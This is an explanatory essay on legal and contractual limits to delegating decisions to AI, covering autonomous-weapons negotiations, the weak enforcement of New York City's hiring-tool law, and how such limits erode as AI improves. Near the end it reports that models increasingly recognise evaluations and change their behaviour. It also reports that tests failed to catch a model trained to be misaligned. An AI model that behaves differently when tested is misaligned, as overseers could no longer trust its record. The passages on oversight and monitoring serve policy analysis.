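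A supplier can impose a firmer limit through its contract. As Liang recounts, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and took coercive action against the company in February and March. The clause Anthropic defended ruled out a category of use in advance, whereas "any lawful use" leaves the question to the laws of war, which consist largely of standards, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

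### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before its review conference in November, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

That agreement had been hard to reach. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described late American and Russian changes to a draft that most countries supported. The United States preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty because it considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. The United States also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries about the text.

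At the review conference, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but the proposal failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN resolution in October.

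The Red Cross's proposal combines the two forms. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, which is close to a fixed rule because engineers can examine what a weapon's sensors are set to detect. It would also prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which is a general standard. The first prohibition would not cover a weapon that attacks vehicles, however many people were inside, so the treaty would have to protect those people through the second prohibition or through its restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

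### Why states agree on vague words

In comparing rules and standards, Kaplow assumes that someone will eventually decide what a standard requires. When two states promise to keep "meaningful" control, usually no court can decide this without their consent. Each state then applies its own reading, so the standard saves them the work of writing a rule but never gains the clarity that case law would give it.

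Translation makes this worse because the weapons convention has six equally authentic language versions. The French *contrôle* and the Russian *kontrol* often mean checking or monitoring, so an operator who only watches a screen might satisfy a promise of human control in those languages but not in English. Numbers and physical descriptions are easier to translate. Even without a translation problem, Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen understanding differed on whether humans would be "involved" or in "control".

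Vague wording is also often deliberate, because it lets governments that disagree sign the same text. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. InfoCom, a Greek outlet, reported that negotiators spent hours of the last night in Geneva arguing over a few words. They chose the verb "elaborate", which lets supporters of a treaty believe that they have started writing one without requiring opponents to agree.

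Such wording can keep talks going, but it can also cause harm later. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, they agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans issued their own definition, which the Soviets did not accept. The Soviets later deployed a much larger missile and regarded it as light. In their next agreement, signed in 1979, the two countries defined a heavy missile by its weight and the load it could carry.

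States that want a fixed rule can negotiate without those that refuse it. InfoCom reports that some observers now recommend this for autonomous weapons. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, since campaigners and willing governments moved the negotiations outside the weapons convention. The treaty defines a banned mine by what sets it off, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, and five European countries that border Russia have since left. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might be clear and widely supported, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them.

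### Lists that a technical body can update

Another possibility is to write exact categories and let a technical body change them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that works this way. The treaty restricts research, but the same structure would work for delegation. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* lists five kinds of restricted research, including better methods for creating frontier models and the design of more efficient AI chips. An international body would class each restricted activity as Banned or as Controlled, which means that governments must monitor it and make it available for review.

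The body could also interpret the categories when researchers ask about them, move the boundary between Controlled and Banned, and change the definition of restricted research. Researchers would therefore get an answer before they act, which a standard does not provide. The list could also keep up with technology, and the notes accompanying the draft give a good reason why it should. AlphaGo, a leading AI system in 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages by which developers now describe training and using a model, so a list based on today's stages may be a poor fit for systems a decade from now.

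The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general standard with a list. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. It also lists particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, members agreed to add agents of that type to the list. They were already illegal as weapons, but listing them gave inspectors specific chemicals to look for.

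A group of banks could copy this. Their agreement might state a general duty to keep people in charge of decisions that seriously affect customers, then list repossessions as Banned for software and mortgage refusals as Controlled, with logs open to a joint body. If the banks later started using AI agents to renegotiate debts, the body could add that to the list within months instead of waiting for a new agreement.

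The power to update a list of prohibited uses can also be used to loosen it. The US Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026, and its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer has to consult other officials, record the reasons and stay within the law. The department still prohibits relying solely on AI for arrests or for denying benefits, but the officer can now waive that prohibition where no other law or government-wide policy requires it.

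The joint body would need protection from its own members too. In MIRI's draft, every member state sends a representative to the body that controls the list. If ten banks set up their body the same way, all ten could save money by removing mortgage refusals from the list, and the applicants harmed by this would have no vote. The agreement could give customers' representatives some of the seats, and let a simple majority add an item but require three-quarters to remove one. It could also impose a six-month delay on changes that loosen the list, to give legislators time to object.

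## How organisations get round the limits

The example lender could keep every file open for ten minutes, as a bright-line rule might require, and still let software reject applicants. Organisations can often rearrange their decisions, or describe them differently, so that a limit no longer applies. Decomposition splits a decision into steps too small for the limit to cover. Relabelling gives the decision another name, such as triage, a default or a setting. Advisory framing describes the AI's choice as advice and records a person as the decision-maker.

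Organisations can do all of this without meaning to evade the limits. Banks sorted borrowers into risk bands long before anyone proposed limiting AI, and many employers believe that their software only advises them. A law that punishes only deliberate evasion will therefore miss many cases, while ignoring intent would penalise some innocent people.

### Advisory framing and New York City's hiring law

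The best evidence comes from hiring. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that did badly. Like a delegation limit, the law needs a rule for when it applies, although it does not restrict how much employers delegate.

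The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's 2023 rule, this means the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. The law does not cover a tool that merely advises, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool fits that description.

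Suppose the example lender hires in New York City and chooses among shortlisted applicants by adding up points.

| How the bank divides 100 points | Points from AI | Covered by the law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI score 40, interview 30, references 30 | 40 | Yes |
| AI score 33, interview 33, references 34 | 33 | No |
| AI skills score 30, AI "culture fit" score 30, interview 40 | 60 | Probably not |

In the second row, the bank avoids the limit by taking seven points away from the AI. In the last row, the two AI scores together supply most of the points, but neither alone outweighs the interview. A court might add them together, although the wording does not require it.

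Official weights can also understate the AI's influence. Suppose that interviewers and referees give nearly everyone a mark between 70 and 75, while AI scores run from 20 to 95. In the second row, where the AI score has a third of the official weight, it can separate two applicants by about 25 points. The other two criteria together can separate them by only about three, so the AI would settle nearly every comparison.

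An inspector could check whether an AI score was only advice by recalculating the ranking without it. If seven of the ten people a bank hired would have missed out, the score was more than advice. This test requires the bank to keep every applicant's marks. It can also overstate the score's influence, because in a close contest almost any criterion can change the winner, including a score the employer treated as minor.

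### What low compliance proves

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They did this in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement of the law began. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

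A rate of 5% does not prove that any particular employer broke the law, although it looks like mass evasion. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have kept the results private or posted them where nobody finds them. Employers can email notices to applicants, and the students would not have seen these because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law.

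Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This suggests that employers often judged themselves out of scope, but few replied, and some of the 23 may have been right. Another employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city to comply with the law. Its website might look the same as that of an employer evading the law, even though the law had reduced how much it delegated to AI.

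The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants. Gerchick et al. (2025) later counted 44 public audit reports as of November 2024. That is still few for a city with many thousands of employers, but nobody knows how many there should be.

The published results may also look better than the full set would. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. By US convention, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Fines for not publishing could reach at most $547,500 a year, whereas publishing a bad result might help someone win a much larger discrimination claim.

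Groves, Metcalf and colleagues provide more direct evidence about scope in *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. The interviewees agreed that employers had too much freedom to decide whether the law covered them. Some described lobbying by AI vendors and large employers to weaken the definition. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Auditors would gain business from a broader law, but their account fits what the 23 employers said.

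The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

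The Comptroller's findings are better evidence of breaches than the 5% figure because these companies had published audits, but the findings show nothing about employers that published none. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities under a new commissioner.

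### Relabelling

Organisations can get round a limit that depends on a particular word by relabelling what they do. Suppose only human officers may "refuse" a loan. The lender could send weak applications to a queue called "triage", which nobody reads, until the applicants give up. It could set applications to close by default after 30 days unless an officer reopens them. Or it could call its cut-off score a setting and argue that people made all the year's refusals in January, when a committee chose 80%.

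That argument may be enough if the limit is only meant to keep people in charge of lending policy, but not if it is meant to give each applicant some human attention.

Lawmakers can respond by defining a decision by its function, as New York City's rule does. It covers any prediction or classification that helps determine whether someone should advance, so an employer can't avoid the rule by calling a rejection a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The word "delay" in California's SB 1120 similarly covers requests held up in a triage queue.

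Definitions still leave gaps. New York's rule protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so it does not protect those whom software passes over when it searches a database of CVs for people to invite. The rule also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chose its inputs and their weights. Groves and colleagues point out that this leaves out a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. A bank could copy the weights a model had learned, round them, and have a manager adopt them as policy. The scores would hardly change, and the city would have to argue that a computer had still chosen the weights.

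The city could close this gap by covering every formula, but it would then regulate many that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence also decides outcomes without anyone using judgement.

### Decomposition: a refusal that nobody made

The law described earlier allows only an officer to refuse a loan. The bank's software now refuses 200,000 applications a year by itself. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 33,000 hours a year, half of the 40 officers' working time. The bank could avoid this work by never refusing an application.

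The bank's software would put these applicants in the lowest risk band, and the bank would charge that band 60% interest, if the law allows it. On a $5,000 loan over three years, an applicant would pay about $302 a month, compared with $166 at 12%. If 98% of the applicants withdrew when they saw the offer, 196,000 people would leave without a loan, and the bank's records would show no refusals.

| Step | What happens | What the bank can claim |
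|---|---|---|
| Risk band | Software puts the applicant in the lowest band | This is only an estimate |
| Price | The price list turns the band into a rate of 60% | A committee of people approved the list |
| Offer | Software sends the offer | The bank agreed to lend |
| Withdrawal | The applicant declines | The applicant made this decision |

Each claim is defensible, but together they hide that software turned away 196,000 people. The other 4,000 accept the loan and may be worse off than if the bank had refused them, since they were already poor risks at 12% and now owe nearly twice as much each month.

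Organisations can also get round the limits by accident. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the result. Each step is done competently, but the analyst's doubts may be lost along the way. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it explains why checking each step separately can miss a bad decision, and why the executive may know too little to reject it.

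Separate checks can miss discrimination in the same way. Suppose an employer uses three tools in a row, and at each stage the women who remain advance at 85% of the men's rate. Each tool passes the 0.8 convention. Over the whole process, women succeed at only

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61%

of the men's rate. New York's rule requires an audit even when a tool only screens applicants at an early stage, which prevents employers from exempting a tool because a person makes the final choice. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule does not specify whether the audit must cover the tool alone, the whole process or a part of it. An employer could therefore publish three reassuring audits of a process that fails as a whole.

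### Judging a decision by its effect

A court can look past the steps a decision was split into and consider what happened to the applicant. The EU's highest court did this in the SCHUFA case when it held that a score can itself be the decision. US lending law has a narrower test of this kind. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that offers credit on substantially different terms from those requested must treat the case as adverse action if the applicant does not take up the offer. The lender must then give her the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

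If an applicant had asked for 12% and turned down the example lender's offer of 60%, that offer would probably meet this test. But a bank whose form never asks what rate she wants could reply that it had offered the loan she requested. To close that gap, a regulator could treat a whole price band as refused if fewer than, say, 5% of its applicants accept. The lowest band, where 2% accept, would count. But the bank could lower the rate until 6% accepted. Another 8,000 people would then borrow, and 188,000 would still leave without an officer looking at their files.

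Without a threshold, an effect test covers far too many cases. Some applicants withdraw because they find a cheaper loan or decide not to buy a car. If a quarter of the 700,000 applicants whom the software approves dropped out for such reasons, officers would have to review 175,000 withdrawals even though the bank had turned none of those applicants away.

Discrimination law limits this problem by letting organisations justify a discriminatory effect. New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to confirm that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can defend an AI tool by showing that it is job-related and serves a business necessity that no less discriminatory practice could meet. By contrast, in April 2025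 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on discriminatory effect a low priority.

The same defence would work poorly in a limit on delegation. Even if the lender proved that 60% is a fair price for the risk, software would still have settled the outcome for 196,000 people, which is what the limit was supposed to prevent.

### Adding related steps together

US law has long dealt with people who split up cash deposits. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and if a bank knows that several transactions on the same day are by or for one person, it must add them together. Deliberately splitting deposits to avoid a report, which lawyers call structuring, is a crime even if the person spreads the deposits over several days and earned the money legally.

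A similar aggregation rule for loans could treat all the automated steps that affect one application as a single decision. The risk band, price and offer would then count as one decision made by software, since no officer considered the applicant at any stage. The committee that approved the price list would not count, because it never dealt with her case. But aggregation would not turn an offer into a refusal, so the law would still need an effect test. It helps more with the two AI scores of 30 points each, which would add up to 60 and clearly outweigh the interview.

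Steps in a decision are harder to add up than cash because they have no common unit, and almost everything a bank does with a loan application is related to the outcome. If the rule included the software that checks an applicant's address, every loan would count as automated, even if an officer had spent an hour on it, and the rule would be as broad as the "assisted" trigger that California abandoned. A narrower rule that covered only steps that could change the outcome would leave the bank and the regulator arguing about which steps those are. The rule would also have to cover steps taken outside the bank, because a bank might buy its risk bands from another company.

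The offence of structuring depends on purpose, which is harder to prove against an organisation with an ordinary commercial reason for its actions. The example lender could point out that nearly all banks price by risk. In 1994 the Supreme Court made structuring harder to prosecute by requiring proof that the defendant knew it was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

Making cases easier to prove also caught people who had little to hide. In 2013 the US tax authority seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and had deposited her takings in amounts below $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her, and the government eventually returned the money. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A small lender that had always priced its loans in separate steps could be caught in a similar way if a regulator treated the steps themselves as proof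 of evasion.

### Making the organisation prove its case

Another answer is for the law to presume that the limit applies unless the organisation proves otherwise. California's SB 947 does this for dismissals once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make the decision. New York City's law has no such presumption, and one person Groves and colleagues interviewed considered the burden of proof impossible for a job seeker who has been harmed. A job seeker who has never seen her score cannot know how much weight the employer gave it.

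The city could require every employer that advertises jobs there to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why the law does not apply. The statement would say whether the employer uses a scoring tool and how much weight it gives the tool. An employer that published neither would be in breach, so outsiders could measure non-compliance. The 23 employers that considered themselves exempt would have to publish their reasons, which a rejected applicant or a former recruiter could contradict.

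Requiring every employer to state whether it uses AI would burden many that have done nothing wrong. A café that hires two waiters a year would have to declare that it uses no AI, so the city would probably have to exempt small businesses. The department would also have to check the statements. It reviewed 32 audits in about two years and apparently missed most of the problems. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 statements would take more than 60 years. Public bodies are similarly difficult to check. City & State (2026) reported on a state audit that examined New York City's own use of AI and its reliance on agencies to report which tools they have.

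A presumption that software made every decision would encourage the example lender to keep records, but not necessarily to think harder about applicants. The bank could have an officer tick a box marked "considered" on each offer, which would still be rubber-stamping. The presumption could also lead to punishment for a bank that had used officers but lost the files. That might be acceptable when the result is a fine or a second look at an application, but much less so when a manager could go to prison.

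### Comparing human and AI outcomes

A regulator could also compare how similar applicants fare when people decide and when software does. Suppose it took 4,000 applications from the lender's lowest band, sent a random half to officers who could not see the band or the price, and left the rest to the software. If the officers lent to 240 of their 2,000 applicants, and 40 of the other 2,000 accepted the 60% offer, the shares receiving loans would be 12% and 2%. Chance would shift that gap of ten percentage points by less than two either way. The comparison would show that the price list was turning away people whom officers would have accepted, even if the bank did not call this a refusal.

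The officers might still be wrong. If half of their 240 borrowers defaulted, the software's caution would look sensible, and many of the borrowers would have been better off without a loan. If the officers instead lent to 2%, as the software did, the comparison would find no difference, although software would still be deciding for nearly 200,000 people. Statistics can show whether delegation changes results, but not how much an organisation delegates, because it could delegate every decision and get the same results.

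Impact ratios are also unreliable for small groups, where one person's score can change the ratio substantially. In one worked example in New York's rule, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, so their impact ratio is 1.00. If one of the three had scored slightly lower, the ratio would have been 0.67, well below the 0.8 convention. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%. If employers had to defend every ratio below 0.8, they would often have to defend differences caused by chance.

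The organisation being audited usually supplies the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's records that would give excellent results, but added that they would never do so themselves. A regulator comparing loans would have to draw the sample itself, before the bank knew which applications it would include.

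## Whether a limit keeps its meaning as AI improves

Even when an organisation obeys a limit in good faith, the limit may restrict it less every year, because the AI improves while the wording stays the same. The number in the rule can stop reflecting change, reviewers can lose the ability to judge the AI's work, or compliance can become so expensive that organisations press lawmakers to drop the rule. For example, required ratios of overseers to machines go out of date as the machines need less attention, and the threat of personal liability weakens as software makes fewer mistakes.

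### Numbers that stop registering change

Pistillo and colleagues think the usual measures of how much work AI does at AI companies, such as its share of the code, are saturated or soon will be, meaning so close to their maximum or minimum that further change in AI's role barely affects them. Claude's share of Anthropic's code is already above 90%, and it would hardly change if the company also let Claude choose what to build.

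People review almost none of what AI does. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50. This implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 0.0001% or less.

Suppose a law had required people to read 1% of transcripts when a company produced 10,000 a week. At ten minutes each, the work would have taken 17 hours a week. At Anthropic's present volume, the same law would require 500,000 to a million readings a week, enough work for about 2,100 to 4,200 full-time employees, while the whole company has a little over 3,500. A law that required 100 readings a week would still be easy to obey, but it would cover only one or two of every million transcripts.

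A measure keeps its meaning longer if it does not depend on the volume of AI work, like the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss in a seeded-error test. A miss rate of 10% describes the quality of the checks equally well whether a company has a thousand agents or a million, although the planted flaws would have to get harder to find as the agents improved.

### When reviewers can no longer judge the work

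Wilmers and colleagues estimate that each of Anthropic's marketing staff would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their agents. Each of its finance staff would need 43 hours, and each engineer or researcher 424, although a week has only 168, as Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. Reviewers can read only part of the output, as managers do with their staff's emails, but they then have to choose which part to read or let AI choose for them.

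Hiring more people can help with the volume of work, but not with work that nobody understands. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging in a document that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They expect the problem to grow once agents set research priorities, because people may then lose track of the agents' goals as well as their methods.

Suppose the example lender buys new software that weighs 3,000 details of an applicant's spending and recommends refusing a woman with a steady income and no debts. The loan officer sees nothing wrong with the application. The officer can approve the loan and overrule software that is right more often than she is, or refuse it for reasons she cannot follow. A sign-off rule allows both, but neither is the informed check that the rule was probably meant to ensure.

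The lender could check the results instead, since borrowers eventually repay or default. But this takes years, and it works much less well for decisions without a clear outcome, such as which line of research to pursue.

The supply of capable reviewers may shrink too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones.

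### What it costs to obey

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a process helps less and less, because the rest takes as long as before. If people keep steps that take a share h of the original time, and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole process runs

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

times faster. Suppose a large business loan takes the example lender 100 hours, including ten for an officer's visits and decision. If AI does the other 90 hours' work 50 times faster, that part takes 1.8 hours and the whole takes 11.8, so the bank works about 8.5 times faster than before. If AI also did the officer's part at that speed, the loan would take two hours, and the bank would work 50 times faster.

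| Speed of the AI's steps | Speed of the whole process, with the officer | Further gain from replacing her | Her share of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.6 times | 1.4 times | 36% |
| 50 times | 8.5 times | 5.9 times | 85% |
| 500 times | 9.8 times | 51 times | 98% |

The officer spends ten hours on the loan in every row, but keeping her makes the process 1.4 times slower in the first row and 51 times slower in the last. A bank might accept the first delay for the sake of caution, but the second would be much harder to defend, especially if a rival had already removed its officers. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this kind of delay does the most harm to AI companies, which expect that an early lead could become permanent.

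Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, which suggests that people already slow AI down a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues took that figure from Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic's workforce, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports it as a share of elapsed time. According to Hale's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (2026), it applies to interactive sessions, so it doesn't cover agents that run without anybody taking part. Without the waiting, these sessions would take a fifth of the time.

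That does not mean the company would achieve five times as much. An employee with six agents can attend to only one at a time, so the others wait even if she never stops working, but the company pays no wages for idle software. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A bank can also hire more officers to handle more loans at once. The officer's ten hours would then delay each loan without limiting how many the bank makes. A delay matters much less to someone buying a house than to a trading firm or an army.

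The human part can also grow, because faster agents need more managing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

People also loosen their supervision without any change in the rules. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic (2025) found that the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs at the company rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less.

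### When AI decides better than people

Where AI makes better decisions than people, a limit can harm the people it was meant to protect. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. If that estimate held for all traffic in a city with 100 such crashes a year, a law requiring human drivers would lead to 85 more of them a year than switching entirely to driverless cars.

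The estimate may not apply that widely. The cars drove mostly on city streets, and Waymo produced the study, although a journal reviewed it. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths alone. Still, the reduction in serious crashes is large, and the burden of proof is shifting to those who want a human driver.

Breast cancer screening is a less extreme case. European clinics usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared this practice with a system in which software scored the scans, sent most of them to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, though some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. The trial supports relaxing a rule that requires two human readers, but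 it doesn't support removing radiologists, because they still made the decisions.

As the software improves, the example lender's officers could start causing more errors than they prevent, even if they work the same way. Suppose they correct half of the software's wrong recommendations in the 100,000 borderline cases and mistakenly overturn 2% of the right ones.

| Software's error rate | Wrong decisions without officers | Wrong decisions with officers |
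|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,480 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,048 |

In practice the officers would probably overturn fewer recommendations as they came to trust the software. That would reduce the harm, but their review would also have less effect.

### When the purpose is to keep power with people

Supporters of limits can reply that a limit on delegation may exist so that people can still refuse, object or take a decision back, rather than to make decisions more accurate. Similarly, elections let people remove a government that ignores them, and few people defend elections by claiming that voters always choose the most competent candidate.

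Keeping power with people does not justify every limit. Having officers confirm a million small loans gives nobody much power over the bank. Reserving repossessions for people does, and so does requiring a human majority on the committee that sets the lending threshold. A rule that the software may run only while officers are on duty also gives them power, because they could stop it by striking. Proficiency mandates matter more than before, since people cannot take back decisions they no longer know how to make. Personal liability for errors does little for this purpose, but liability for breaching the other limits would still help. A cap on the share of decisions that are automated helps only if it gives more weight to the most important decisions.

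Some tasks, such as driving, give people power that is easy to miss. In May 2018 Brazilian truck drivers blocked roads for about ten days, and the government cut the price of diesel. If the country's trucks had been driverless, the government could have ignored the drivers. But keeping people at the wheel to preserve one group's bargaining power would mean accepting avoidable injuries, and a government that cared about that power could probably find a safer way to protect it.

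### Expiry dates, reviews and thresholds

An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a limit, but the limit disappears if they do nothing. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" ended in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Firms that wanted to delegate more decisions to AI would only have to block renewal, which is usually easier than winning a repeal.

Lawmakers could instead put the expiry date on the permission to delegate. US copyright law generally forbids people to break digital locks on films and software, and the exemptions granted by the Librarian of Congress last three years unless the Librarian renews them. If the example lender's permission to refuse small loans by software lapsed every two years, the bank would have to show each time that it still deserved the permission. An overworked regulator that missed a renewal deadline might then shut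 down a useful system, which would hurt applicants as well as the bank.

Scheduled reviews avoid both kinds of sudden change, but may be too infrequent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the European Commission to consider every year whether to change its lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, while Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time at about four. If either trend held, AI would handle tasks three to eight times longer by the first annual review, and at least 100 times longer after four years.

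A threshold can respond faster because it takes effect when something happens, not on a set date. Some thresholds automatically lift restrictions once AI is good enough, but IFP proposes thresholds that impose them. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to spreading existing AI tools or making further automation safer.

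IFP argues that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such a threshold, since those who expect slow progress would expect it never to apply. The threshold also makes compliance cheaper, because the company can put its resources to other profitable uses. But somebody has to measure reliably where companies stand relative to the threshold, and those near it would have a reason to report low figures.

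### Approvals that loosen as a system proves reliable

Some AI developers and safety researchers favour graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements once a system has proved reliable. Aviation has long used a similar approach. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. As engines improved, the FAA extended this to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, for airlines and aircraft that met strict conditions. The three-hour limit required no more than about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours of engine operation. The looser limit still served its purpose, because that purpose was only safety and engine shutdowns can be counted objectively.

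The example lender could try something similar. If its software made 300 decisions without an error, the bank could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free decisions. Officers could check that many in about 5% of their annual time if they spent an hour on each.

A lending error enters the bank's record only if someone notices it. If the software were wrong in 4% of cases and officers noticed one error in four, the record would show an error rate of 1%. Officers who approved everything would produce a perfect record, which would seem to justify less supervision. The bank would therefore need to test whether its officers catch deliberately planted errors before it could trust its record of the software.

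AI agents may also behave differently when tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour. They add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, or to pursue goals its developers did not want. An engine cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour, so a good record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an engine.

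Relaxing a limit for reliable AI systems makes sense if the limit exists to prevent mistakes. But it defeats a limit meant to keep power with people, because the exempted systems are the ones people would find hardest to do without, and eventually nobody approves anything. Lawmakers could combine the two purposes by letting software decide small loans alone once it has proved reliable, but never letting it repossess homes or relax the rule itself.

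A regulator would also have to be able to tighten the requirement again. California suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. This caused little disruption, partly because human drivers were still available to carry the passengers. If the example lender's software performed well enough to be allowed to decide nine-tenths of the borderline cases, four officers could handle the remaining 10,000 at 38 minutes each, and the bank might dismiss the other 36. If the software then began to fail, the bank would have to hire and train 36 people before it could return to the old rule. Until then, the regulator would have to either accept faulty decisions or leave most borderline cases undecided.
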